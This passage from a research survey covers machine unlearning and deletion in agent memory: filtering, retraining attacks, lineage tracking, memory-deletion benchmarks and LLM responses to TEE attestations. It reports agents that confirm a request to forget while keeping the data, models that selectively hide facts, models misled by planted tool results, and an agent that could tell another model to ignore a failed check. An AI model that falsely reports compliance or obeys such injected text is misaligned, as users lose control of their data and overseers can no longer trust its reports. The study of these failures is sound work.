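A company can avoid the problem by never training on the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered the data in two stages:

1. A program looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. More than 90% of the documents passed and needed no further check.
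2. A small language model read the rest and removed those that it judged to be on the unwanted topic.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped this stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about the missing topic to see how long they would stay ignorant of it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The difference makes sense, because a filtered model has to learn the subject, while an unlearned one may still hold the knowledge and only need to start using it again. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the text in the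 original training, so someone with more data and training time might overcome the filtering.

Filtering suits whole topics that a company can identify in advance. It can't satisfy a request to delete one transcript from an existing model unless the company retrains the model. But the buyer's company could choose never to train on negotiations, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

Distillation is a possible compromise for a model that already exists. The company first applies the usual unlearning method to the existing model, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's output on other text. The new model learns only from that output, so knowledge absent from the output has no obvious way to transfer. The company still has to pay for a good deal of new training, and it should put the new model through the same retraining test, because hidden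 knowledge might influence the old model's output in ways nobody noticed.

### Giving an unlearned model tools

Most of these tests question a model on its own, but an agent can also search the web or a database. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to make three models forget facts about famous people, then tested them with and without such tools. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

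| Model | Original, alone | Original, with tools | Unlearned, alone | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |

With tools, the largest unlearned model did almost as well as the original. But the tools contained the answers, so a model that had never learned the facts could have looked them up too. The result therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model still held them in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use knowledge about biological threats when someone gave it to them, even though they had never learned it in training.

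Whether a successful search shows that the company broke its promise depends on what it promised. If it promised only to remove the seller's minimum from its model, and the buyer's agent later finds the figure in an old advertisement, the company has kept its promise. If the agent finds it in the company's own saved transcripts, the unlearning may have worked even though the deletion failed. A company that promised its agent would never reveal the figure has broken that promise in both cases. Chen and colleagues mean this last kind of promise, and they accept that an answer found by searching isn't always a failure of unlearning.

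The proposed remedy is to train the model further in a simulated environment with tools. The model loses points for revealing or searching for a fact it was meant to forget, and gains points for refusing. This reduced the scores with tools to 47.5, 41.5 and 33.8. The training is useful for keeping an agent from disclosing something, but it changes the agent's behaviour without removing the knowledge. It also makes the agent less like a counterpart that was never exposed to the fact, which would have no reason to avoid searching for it.

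*Can Agents Truly Forget?*, by contrast, found that giving unlearned models a search tool lowered their average score on the forgotten authors, from 29.7 to 12.9. These authors are fictional and come from the TOFU benchmark. The experiment covered three unlearning methods and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Most of the difference arose because the search tool made the models worse at answering questions in general. Their scores on the authors they were meant to remember also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3. Qwen3-8B returned nothing for 25% to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, depending on the unlearning method. In one case, it answered a question about one author with the life story of another. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tools raised the unlearned models' scores on related facts they were meant to keep, for example from 45.1 to 80.7 for Qwen-3-8B.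 Those models were able to use their tools, and they found the forgotten facts as well as these.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* also leaves unclear whether its search tool could have found the forgotten facts. One passage describes a store with no record of the forgotten authors, while another lists records for all 200 authors. If the facts were missing from the store, the low scores do not show whether search can restore them.

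Agents can also expose a fact without stating it in their final answer. Yu and colleagues checked six places where a secret might appear, including the agent's written reasoning and the results its tools return. In one test, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date remained in the database result the agent had just read. When the secret was in the prompt or in a searchable store, it appeared in at least one of these places in 22% to 86% of cases. TOFU and MUSE would have detected no leak, because they test only what is in a model's weights.

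### Settling the question for one model

To find out whether a model still holds some knowledge, a tester needs access to its weights and, ideally, a comparable model that was never trained on the relevant data. If the data came from a late round of training, the company can make this second model by returning to the version it saved before that round and repeating the training without the data. The tester then switches off both models' tools and external memory and runs the same checks on each, including reworded questions, free answers as well as multiple choice, other languages, rounding the weights, and retraining on some of the forgotten facts. The most important comparison is between the two models' results on the forgotten facts that were left out of the retraining.

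A counterpart that was never exposed to the knowledge shows how high a model can score without it. Deeb and Roger's counterpart scored 31.2%, above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because they tried six training speeds and kept the best result from six rounds of training. An unlearned model that scored 31% on the same test would have given no sign of remembering anything, while one that scored 60% would clearly have kept some of the knowledge.

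A tester can sometimes do without a counterpart. If a model recites a distinctive 200-token passage after a ten-token prompt, the prompt was too short to have supplied the passage. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of test as a minimum standard.

The best result a company can hope for is that its model matches the counterpart on every check, but even that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a model might hide each fact in a different part of its weights, so recovering some facts wouldn't recover the rest. They built one model that hid certain people's birth years but still gave others from the same set. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect facts that are hidden fairly selectively, but a future method might hide them more thoroughly.

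These checks also work better for many facts than for one. The buyer's company could retrain its model on half of the sellers' minimums it had tried to remove, then test whether the model could state the other half. If it could, the company would have good reason to think the $12,000 figure was still in the model too. The private seller's agent can't run any of these checks, because it has neither the weights nor the other sellers' data.

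## What survives when an agent's memory record is deleted?

The buyer's company may never train a model on the car negotiation. Its agent is more likely to keep the $12,000 figure in external memory, where deleting a record is easy. People disagree about what else the holder must delete. On the narrowest view, the holder keeps its promise by deleting only the record that states the figure. A stricter view also requires deleting every memory the agent made from that record. The strictest view extends this to unrelated records that someone could combine to work out the figure.

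### Deleted facts that came back

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that three commercial assistants tested in August 2026 each used a fact after the user had tried to remove it.

In the ChatGPT example, the user shared a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next interaction. Users can delete a whole conversation, or an entry in the summary ChatGPT keeps between conversations, but not a single message. With Microsoft's Copilot, the user also removed the fact from the list of saved memories, and Copilot said it wouldn't retain the fact. But the fact was still in the chat history, and Copilot later referred to it.

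Google's Gemini lets users delete individual messages. In one test, a user told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there, and which museums to visit. The user later deleted the statement, the question about the river, and Gemini's replies to both, which removed every mention of Paris. Gemini's advice about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user asked for help with a job application that asked for a preferred city, Gemini answered Paris. The test took place outside France, so Gemini didn't get the answer from the user's location.

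These are single demonstrations, and they don't show how often such failures happen. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

### Tainted messages

Deleting every message that mentions Paris failed because Gemini had written other messages with that fact in view. Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by what the model read. One message taints another if the model had it in context when it wrote the other, or had something in context that the message had already tainted. To delete a message $m$, the system must delete the whole set

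$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'\,:\,m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m'),$$

where $\mathrm{context}(m')$ contains the messages that the model read to write $m'$.

Suppose the buyer tells the agent the seller's minimum, and the agent later writes four replies.

| Reply | What it says | What the agent read to write it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The seller's minimum is $12,000 | The buyer's message |
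| B | The buyer, who has $11,000, needs another $1,000 | The buyer's message |
| C | Insurance would cost about $900 a year | A question about insurance |
| D | By saving $250 a month, the buyer can reopen talks in four months | Reply B |

A search for "$12,000" finds only the buyer's message and reply A. But a reader can work out the figure from reply B by addition. Anyone who knows that the buyer had $11,000 can also work it out from reply D, because four months at $250 comes to $1,000. The agent wrote reply D with reply B in view, but not the buyer's message. The message therefore taints A, B and D, so the system must delete all three with it but can keep reply C.

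This definition is deliberately cautious. Like the strict rule in Linera, the encryption system for agent memory, it counts everything the model read, whether or not the model used it. An ordinary chatbot usually reads the latest exchange before each reply, so under this definition each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message can mean deleting everything after it.

The definition also misses some messages because it tracks only what the model wrote. If the buyer later mentions having saved "the missing $1,000", that message also reveals the figure, but the system doesn't link it to the original.

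### DeLLM

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that limits how far taint spreads by restricting what the model reads. It stores all messages in a database. For each new question, it retrieves at most five messages that are similar enough to the question and gives them to a model with no other memory of the conversation. It then records which messages the model read. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows these records forward, and removes everything it reaches.

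The tests used two inexpensive OpenAI models and two sets of questions. The first set covered 100 invented people, each of whom had shared ten facts and then asked the model to delete one. The second covered 40 deleted facts about two invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions about deleted facts that each system answered correctly before and after the deletion request.

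| Model and facts | No memory of the facts | Ordinary memory | DeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, people | 1 | 100, then 96 | 100, then 2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, people | 1.7 | 100, then 98.5 | 100, then 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, authors | 32.5 | 75, then 70 | 95, then 27.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, authors | 35 | 89, then 95 | 92.5, then 37.5 |

A model with no memory of the facts stands in for one that never saw them, and DeLLM came close to it every time. The authors put the remaining differences at one or two of the 40 facts. The systems with ordinary memory mostly ignored requests to forget. One even recalled the facts better afterward, possibly because each request repeated the fact closer to the later question.

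DeLLM still answered every question about the facts that the invented people hadn't asked it to delete. On 100 longer conversations, its accuracy was 79% with one model and 69% with the other, while models that read the whole conversation scored 84% and 76%. DeLLM sometimes failed to retrieve the message that contained the answer.

A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the request. On 20 of the invented people, this left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable and lowered accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. When the method deleted enough messages to match DeLLM's forgetting, accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

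DeLLM may mark a message as unavailable instead of erasing it. This satisfies Ohrimenko's definition because the model can no longer read the message, but someone who obtained the database still could.

### Summaries and separated pieces

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a summary preserves. They planted random codes in conversations and had an agent store a list of key facts from each one. Most lists left the codes out. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, an attacker could recover a code about 21% of the time. Deleting only the original message left that figure unchanged. Rewriting the list from cleaned text, deleting it, or replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced recovery to zero. The deletion test covered only 50 conversations and looked only for exact copies of the codes, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

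In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues compare summaries from agents that were given a secret code with summaries from agents that never saw it. In each pair, one agent receives the code, and the system writes a summary and then deletes the original record. The other agent receives a neutral message instead of the code. The benchmark has two test sets of 200 pairs each, and the second uses kinds of secret and wording not found in the first.

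One direct question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, recovered 68% of the deleted secrets in one set and 64% in the other. It recovered none from the counterparts. The summary joined the original records word for word, so it usually contained a full copy of the secret. In a quarter of the pairs, however, the secret was spread over several records, and the question never recovered it. In the remaining pairs, it recovered 91% of the secrets in one set and 85% in the other.

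The model could combine pieces when the memory labelled them clearly. In a separate test, each secret was a code made up of a region, a word and a number. The system kept the three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, and the complete code appeared nowhere in memory. Qwen and two other models, Mistral and Phi-3, still reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes.

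When the system left out the number, no model produced a complete code, but the models still gave the correct region in 66% to 100% of cases. Counting only complete codes would have shown perfect forgetting, even though an attacker would have had only the number left to guess.

No model revealed a secret after the system deleted along the full lineage, which meant removing every summary that had drawn on the deleted record and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining records. Each of these later tests had 104 pairs, so the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as 2.8%. The result also depends on the benchmark's complete record of where each summary came from, which Saleh and colleagues describe as an idealised case.

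### How an audit can go wrong

AfterDeleteBench mistakenly recorded no disclosures, although about three quarters of the raw replies contained the secret. The scoring program missed them because it checked only the top level, while the instructions asked for the answer in a nested field.

An audit can also put a deleted secret back into memory, because an agent that answers the checker's question may save its answer as a new record. Saleh and colleagues took 76 cases in which Qwen had revealed a secret and asked again in a new session. Qwen revealed the secret again in all 76 cases when the system had let it save its earlier answer, and in 64 when the system had prevented this. For Mistral and Phi-3, the effect was smaller and sometimes went the other way.

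With the mismatched format, the same comparison gave the opposite result. The official count was 72 when the secret was not saved and 55 when it was, as if saving it had helped the agent forget. The secret was in all 76 raw replies both times. A checker should therefore keep the raw replies and question a copy of the agent that it can discard afterwards.

### Plans and cached text

Besides notes and summaries, an agent in the middle of a task may have plans for its next tool calls and a cache that still holds the deleted text. Yao and colleagues found that deleting the memory record alone left leakage unchanged. In 80% of trials with another method, which reduced the source information, agents still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn.

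Their own method uses lineage to find the point at which the information entered, restores the agent to its state at that point, and uses a cleaned history to regenerate everything that came after. In their tests, the result was indistinguishable from restarting the agent completely and needed up to nine times less recomputation.

In the car sale, if the buyer's agent had already scheduled a $12,000 offer for next month, deleting the note about the seller's minimum wouldn't cancel the offer.

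### Requests made in conversation

All of these methods assume the system recognizes that it has to delete something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* examines whether a request to forget, made in ordinary conversation, affects storage. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 long invented dialogues with 135 such requests. Some cover a single fact, while others cover a period of time or a whole category, such as the user's finances. In each dialogue, the assistant confirms that it will comply.

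The benchmark then asks several kinds of question:

- whether the system still gives the fact when asked directly
- whether any of five indirect or deceptive questions can extract it
- whether the system still knows facts that nobody asked it to forget
- whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind

The control version of each dialogue, which shows whether the system ever stored the fact, has small talk in place of the requests.

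No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most satisfied none. This standard is demanding because a system has to pass every question in a request, and the average request has about 15. A system with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would fully satisfy only about 21% of requests. But scores on individual questions were also low, as these percentages show.

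| System | Model | Forgot the fact | Kept other facts | Resisted extraction | Fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| LangMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| LangMem | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
| Whole dialogue in context | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Whole dialogue in context | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |

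In most memory systems, a deletion request could not change the stored data. A basic retrieval system saved the request as one more message, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. LangMem can delete memories during a conversation, but the researchers had to turn this function on because it is off by default. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem also deleted facts that no request had mentioned, such as the user's street address.

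A model that reads the whole dialogue has no memory record to delete, so it can only follow an instruction not to mention the fact. DeepSeek's model often withheld unrelated facts too. In 66 of its 81 failures on those facts, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

When users replaced an old fact with a new one, the systems with the two stronger models usually gave the new one. But the old value was still in storage, and the extraction questions usually elicited it.

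The results show that an agent can confirm a request to forget without changing anything in its memory. The buyer's agent could tell the seller that it had forgotten the $12,000 figure, and its memory system might have stored that statement next to the figure. The results don't show that these systems can't delete, because the researchers never used their delete commands.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark of 1,385 test cases. MemPalace, a system built mainly for recall, failed all 385 adversarial cases.

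### Secrets that the remaining records imply

Lineage finds the memories that an agent made from a deleted record. It doesn't find records that arrived separately and happen to reveal the same thing. Suppose the buyer's agent has deleted the seller's message and everything made from it, but still has these five records:

- a loan application in which the buyer asks for the $1,000 still needed to meet the seller's minimum
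- a bank statement from that week showing $11,000, all of it for the car
- a budget that sets aside $11,000 for the car
- a message in which the buyer tells a friend that the seller would come down by a fifth at most
- the seller's advertisement, with an asking price of $15,000

None of these records states the minimum. The loan application and either the bank statement or the budget together reveal it, because $11,000 plus $1,000 is $12,000. The message to the friend and the advertisement also reveal it together, because $15,000 less a fifth is $12,000. Each of these three pairs is a *sufficient set*, meaning a group of records that implies the secret but would not if any record were removed.

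To prevent anyone from working out the figure, the agent has to delete at least one record from every sufficient set. Deleting the bank statement and the budget isn't enough, because the message to the friend and the advertisement remain. Deleting the loan application breaks two of the pairs, and deleting the message breaks the third. The agent could delete the advertisement instead of the message, but a web search might find the advertisement again.

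In general, let $D$ be the records that state the secret, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of sufficient sets, and $X$ the records that the agent deletes. The secret is gone only if

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets of this kind by hand and placed them in 15 invented stories. Each story has about 2,900 messages and covers one to three months. An average secret has eight clues and about 16 sufficient sets. Three well-chosen deletions break all of an average secret's sets, and no secret needs more than five.

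A test model recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets when given all the clues to each one, but it never recovered a secret from the best single clue. It recovered none once the researchers had removed both the clues and the original statement, so it could not guess the secrets without them.

### What the agent finds and what its records support

Zhang and colleagues measure recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is the share of secrets the agent reveals when someone questions it and it searches its own memory. *Residual recovery* is the share the same model reveals when the researchers skip the search, give it every surviving record that came from the original statement or the clues, and ask the same question.

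These are the percentages for one of the simplest designs, which stores every message separately and writes no summaries, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

| What the system has deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.8 | 100 |
| The original statement | 56.6 | 97.8 |
| The statement and the ten messages that best matched the request | 19.1 | 58.6 |
| The statement and ten messages chosen by a language model | 7.5 | 41.4 |

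After the last kind of cleanup, the remaining records still contained enough information to recover about 189 of the 456 secrets, but the agent revealed only about 34 when questioned. A checker who could only ask questions would have missed about four in five of the recoverable secrets. Another search method or a differently worded question might later find them.

Across five memory designs and four models, between 39% and 76% of the secrets were still recoverable after this cleanup. It failed mainly because the system searched for records similar to the request and deleted those, and clues often don't resemble the secret.

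In one story, the user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm belonging to the wife of its chief financial officer (CFO). Working this out takes four facts, each of which appears in two records:

| Fact | Records that give it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden Advisory | A contract; a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired the firm |
| Nina Shah owns Arden Advisory | A company filing; a letter from Nina as owner |
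| Nina is Ravi's wife | A dinner that they are hosting; a booking for their anniversary |
| Ravi Shah is the CFO | The same note about hiring; a staff list |

The note about hiring gives two of the facts, so there are seven records and eight sets of them sufficient to reveal the secret. The system gathered the 20 messages most similar to the request, but only two of the seven records, the contract and the filing, were among them. Deleting these two broke six of the eight sets, but the note, the letter and either record of the marriage still revealed the secret.

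When the system gathered 30 messages, the note was among them. Deleting it along with the contract would have removed all evidence that the company had hired the firm, but the language model kept the note, which looked like a routine record. With 50 messages, the model deleted the messages about the dinner and the anniversary booking. Nothing then showed that Nina was Ravi's wife, and the secret was no longer recoverable.

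Searching more widely generally worked better than deleting more. The following results are for 144 of the secrets, with the same simple memory design and a DeepSeek model.

| Messages considered | Messages deleted | Deleted messages that weren't clues | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 50.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 39.6% |

Secrets that linked several people or companies, like the one about Arden Advisory, were the hardest to remove. On average, 72% of these were still recoverable after cleanup, compared with 24% of secrets that required adding up values or counting events.

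The researchers wrote the clues to reveal the secrets, so these percentages don't show how often a real person's messages would do the same. They also adapted the cleanup methods from tools designed for recall. A system built for deletion might follow names from one record to the next. That would have led to all seven clues about Arden Advisory, but nobody has tested this yet.

AfterDeleteBench, BEMULA and DeLLM's deletion tests also relied on invented secrets, and AfterDeleteBench and DeLLM used fairly small models. A stronger model might be better both at combining scattered clues and at choosing which ones to delete.

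### What counts as the secret

An agent that works out who owns Arden Advisory may not have broken its promise to forget the user's message. An agent that never saw the message would have the same contract, filing and dinner plans, and could reach the same conclusion. If forgetting is judged by comparison with that agent, an agent has forgotten the message once it has deleted the message and everything made from it. Ameur and colleagues apply the same standard in Linera.

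The user in this story probably wants the fact itself removed, but that could mean deleting the contract and the note about hiring, which the company may need for its accounts. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much their cleanup harmed other tasks. Ohrimenko suggests that a system show the user everything it intends to delete, with the reasons, and ask for confirmation. The user could then at least decide whether removing the secret is worth losing those records.

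The holder and the checker have to agree on whether the promise covers one message, the message and everything made from it, or any set of records that implies the fact. BEMULA had to define this for 13 requests about conclusions that the user had never stated, such as how long the user had lived in their current home. An agent can pass by deleting the address and the moving date, or by keeping both and declining to calculate the answer, but in the second case an intruder who obtained the records could still calculate it.

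Mathematical guarantees also depend on whether they cover a single record or a fact. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that a guarantee for one record becomes weaker for a fact that affects several. If the guarantee for each record has the parameter $\varepsilon$, the standard conversion gives $k\varepsilon$ for a fact that affects $k$ records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the presence of one record can change the probability of any finding by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. For a fact spread over eight records, the limit is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.23. A company could truthfully advertise the limit for one record while giving much weaker protection to the fact its customer cares about.

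### What a checker would need

To test any of these promises, a checker needs access to the agent's storage as well as its answers. Lin and colleagues note that an agent's failure to use a fact doesn't establish that the fact is gone from what it has learned. MemCut's gap between native and residual recovery measures how misleading the answers can be. The checker would have to see summaries, caches and pending plans, which an inspection of the main database alone would miss.

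The checker also needs a matched control, which for these tests is a never-exposed counterpart. One may not be enough, because an agent writes slightly different memories each time. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), on agents that organise information into networks of linked facts, found that this random variation was five times as large as the effect of a deletion. If five is the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect, the checker would need about 200 runs of each agent for the difference to reach two standard errors:

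$$\frac{1}{5\sqrt{2/n}} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 200.$$

Lineage can greatly reduce this work by showing which memories to examine, but few systems keep it in a usable form. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 153 deal with the origins of memories, and most of those only keep a log. Systems tend to lose the links when they condense many records into one, which is when deletion most depends on them. Methods that follow the links also generally assume there are no loops, but agents that delegate tasks to one another can create them.

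Asking an agent where a summary came from is unreliable. In *Keep Your Receipts*, agents' accounts of their own summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, mostly because they wrongly claimed that a summary would still hold after a deletion. The accounts were much more reliable when agents had to give a separate one for each sentence.

Lineage is also hard to reconstruct later. Ohrimenko couldn't use DeLLM's links on a set of existing conversations because nobody had recorded what each message depended on. Ohrimenko had to delete by similarity instead, and the best similarity cut-off for one set of conversations was a poor predictor of the best cut-off for the next. A buyer's company that wants to prove what it deleted therefore has to start recording lineage before the seller names a price.

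## Can an AI agent judge the evidence it is given?

A company with good evidence of deletion still has to convince the checker, which may be a language model. The model receives only the text in its context window, where genuine and fake attestations both appear as a few lines of text. It also runs the same way on an ordinary server as in a TEE, so it can't tell which it is running on.

### An experiment with ten models

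*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model acted for an inventor in the kind of sale that Stephenson and colleagues proposed, where a TEE erases the talks if they fail. A buyer's agent asked for the invention's full technical details, and another language model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). Bottazzi and Park treated more disclosure as a sign that the model believed its environment was secure.

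There were ten inventions and four conditions, and each model faced every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total.

- No protection: the prompt told the agent that it wasn't in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
- Bare claim: the prompt told the agent that it was in a TEE, with no evidence.
- Passing attestation: the prompt made the same claim and required the agent to call a checking tool before replying. The tool reported a valid attestation.
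- Failing attestation: the prompt was the same, but the tool reported a failure.

| Model | No protection | Bare claim | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
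| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check than after the bare claim. On average, the models disclosed even less than they did with no protection, perhaps because a false promise of security is more alarming than an honest warning.

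The bare claim raised average disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 more, mainly because the models responded to the pass in opposite ways. Seven models disclosed more than they had after the bare claim, by a total of 1.25. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less, by a total of 1.03, which cancelled most of the gain. Among the seven, the pass raised disclosure by a further 0.18 on average, compared with 0.13 for the claim.

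The comparison also favours the claim. The claim reversed what the agent had been told, replacing an explicit warning that messages might leak, while the pass only confirmed a promise the agent had already read.

To compare models, Bottazzi and Park calculate how much of each one's response came from the attestation. If the claim changes a model's disclosure by $c$ and the pass then changes it by $a$, the index is

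$$\frac{a}{|c|+|a|}.$$

The index is 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which responded mostly to the attestation, and −0.81 for GPT-4o, which the attestation made more guarded. The index can be high even when the response is small. Grok 3 has the highest, at 0.97, but the pass raised its disclosure by only 0.105, and the claim had almost no effect.

### The Diplomacy trial

Bottazzi and Park began this experiment after a surprising result in an earlier trial. In that trial, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and chance plays no part. They played with ordinary negotiation and with protected negotiation, in which a player's plans would stay secret unless the talks produced a formal pact. With protection, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers had expected more and stronger alliances.

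Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise that they were protected, but they give no figures for the trial, and other explanations are possible. Ordinary talks can leave two players with an informal understanding even if they sign nothing, while protected talks that end without a pact may not. Players can also trust each other and still fail to agree. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations between language models, measures trust separately from outcomes. It uses the term "trust–agreement gap" for the value that agents leave unused.

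### Caution, bargaining and trust

The models may have been right to react more strongly to a failure than to a pass. Anyone who can put a false claim of security in an agent's prompt can probably also make the checking tool report a pass. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true, that a real TEE passes the check 99% of the time, and that a dishonest operator can fake a pass 90% of the time. Then

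$$\Pr[\text{TEE} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 52\%,$$

$$\Pr[\text{TEE} \mid \text{fail}] = \frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 9\%.$$

A pass barely changes the agent's confidence that the other agent has forgotten, while a failure changes it much more. If the operator could fake a pass only 1% of the time, a pass would raise that confidence to 99%.

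This reasoning doesn't explain why three models disclosed *less* after a pass. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of its replies after a pass, but averaged at least 0.44 in the rest. A model that had become more cautious would more likely have disclosed a little less each time. GPT-4o may sometimes have reported the result of the check and waited for the buyer's agent to respond, which would score zero without showing distrust.

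Disclosure also depends on things other than trust. GPT-5.2 disclosed more after a failed check than five of the other models did after a passed one. In Stephenson and colleagues' theory, a protected inventor should disclose everything, but an agent might reasonably hold back some details in its first message to see whether the buyer is serious. The agents' prompt also included an instruction to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, and a note that real TEEs aren't perfectly secure.

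Instructions alone can greatly change how often agents disclose private information. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave agents private messages in which their users refused to work with a certain colleague. Another agent then pressed them for the reason in a company chat that was equally public in every test. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed the preference. A general instruction to protect private information lowered this to 29%, and a stronger, more specific one lowered it to 1%.

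Bottazzi and Park didn't use a real TEE, and the checking tool returned a prepared answer. This probably made little difference, since the models would have read similar text from a real TEE. A real TEE would also have hidden the replies from the researchers. The larger limitation is that newer models have replaced many of the ten tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the newer ones.

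### A related test on a newer model

The closest later evidence comes from *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item, and the model could name a code or abstain. Bronder planted unsupported codes in its context, many of them wrong.

In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, but never when the code appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. When the tool result was marked as unchecked and included other added details, the model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the planted code was right, these changes reduced correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

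In a later study, the model was told to expect two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, which appeared next to each other. The model adopted a wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in plain text. It therefore gave the tool result no more weight than text it had been told to read.

In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. It used the tool in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time. The result is encouraging, though it comes from one model on an artificial task in which nothing suggested that anyone might lie. A model that can't tell a checked claim from an unchecked one may still do well if something trustworthy does the checking.

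### Giving the check to ordinary code

Engineers therefore leave the checking to an ordinary program. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives three reasons not to rely on a model's claim that something complies with a rule. An attacker can make a model assert something false through the text it reads. A model can also give different answers to the same check, and a claim in ordinary prose is too vague to hold anyone to later. Gopalakrishna's system uses a small program, with no language model, to verify a proof that a number is within a limit, which takes about a millisecond.

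In the car sale, the work could be divided as follows:

1. Before the talks, the seller approves one or more negotiation programs and stores their measurements.
2. A checking program on the seller's own computer checks the signature and challenge in the attestation from the buyer's TEE, and compares the measurement with the stored ones.
3. If every check succeeds, the checking program sends the $12,000 figure to the TEE. Otherwise, it sends nothing.
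4. The language model handles the bargaining.

The seller's model shouldn't have the figure before the third step. If it did, the buyer's agent could tell it that the checker was faulty and to ignore the failure, and the model might do so. The checking program doesn't read such messages. Gopalakrishna likewise recommends that software block any controlled action that arrives without a valid proof. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a similar central hub, which compares each proof with the hash of audited code before fixed rules are applied to the result.

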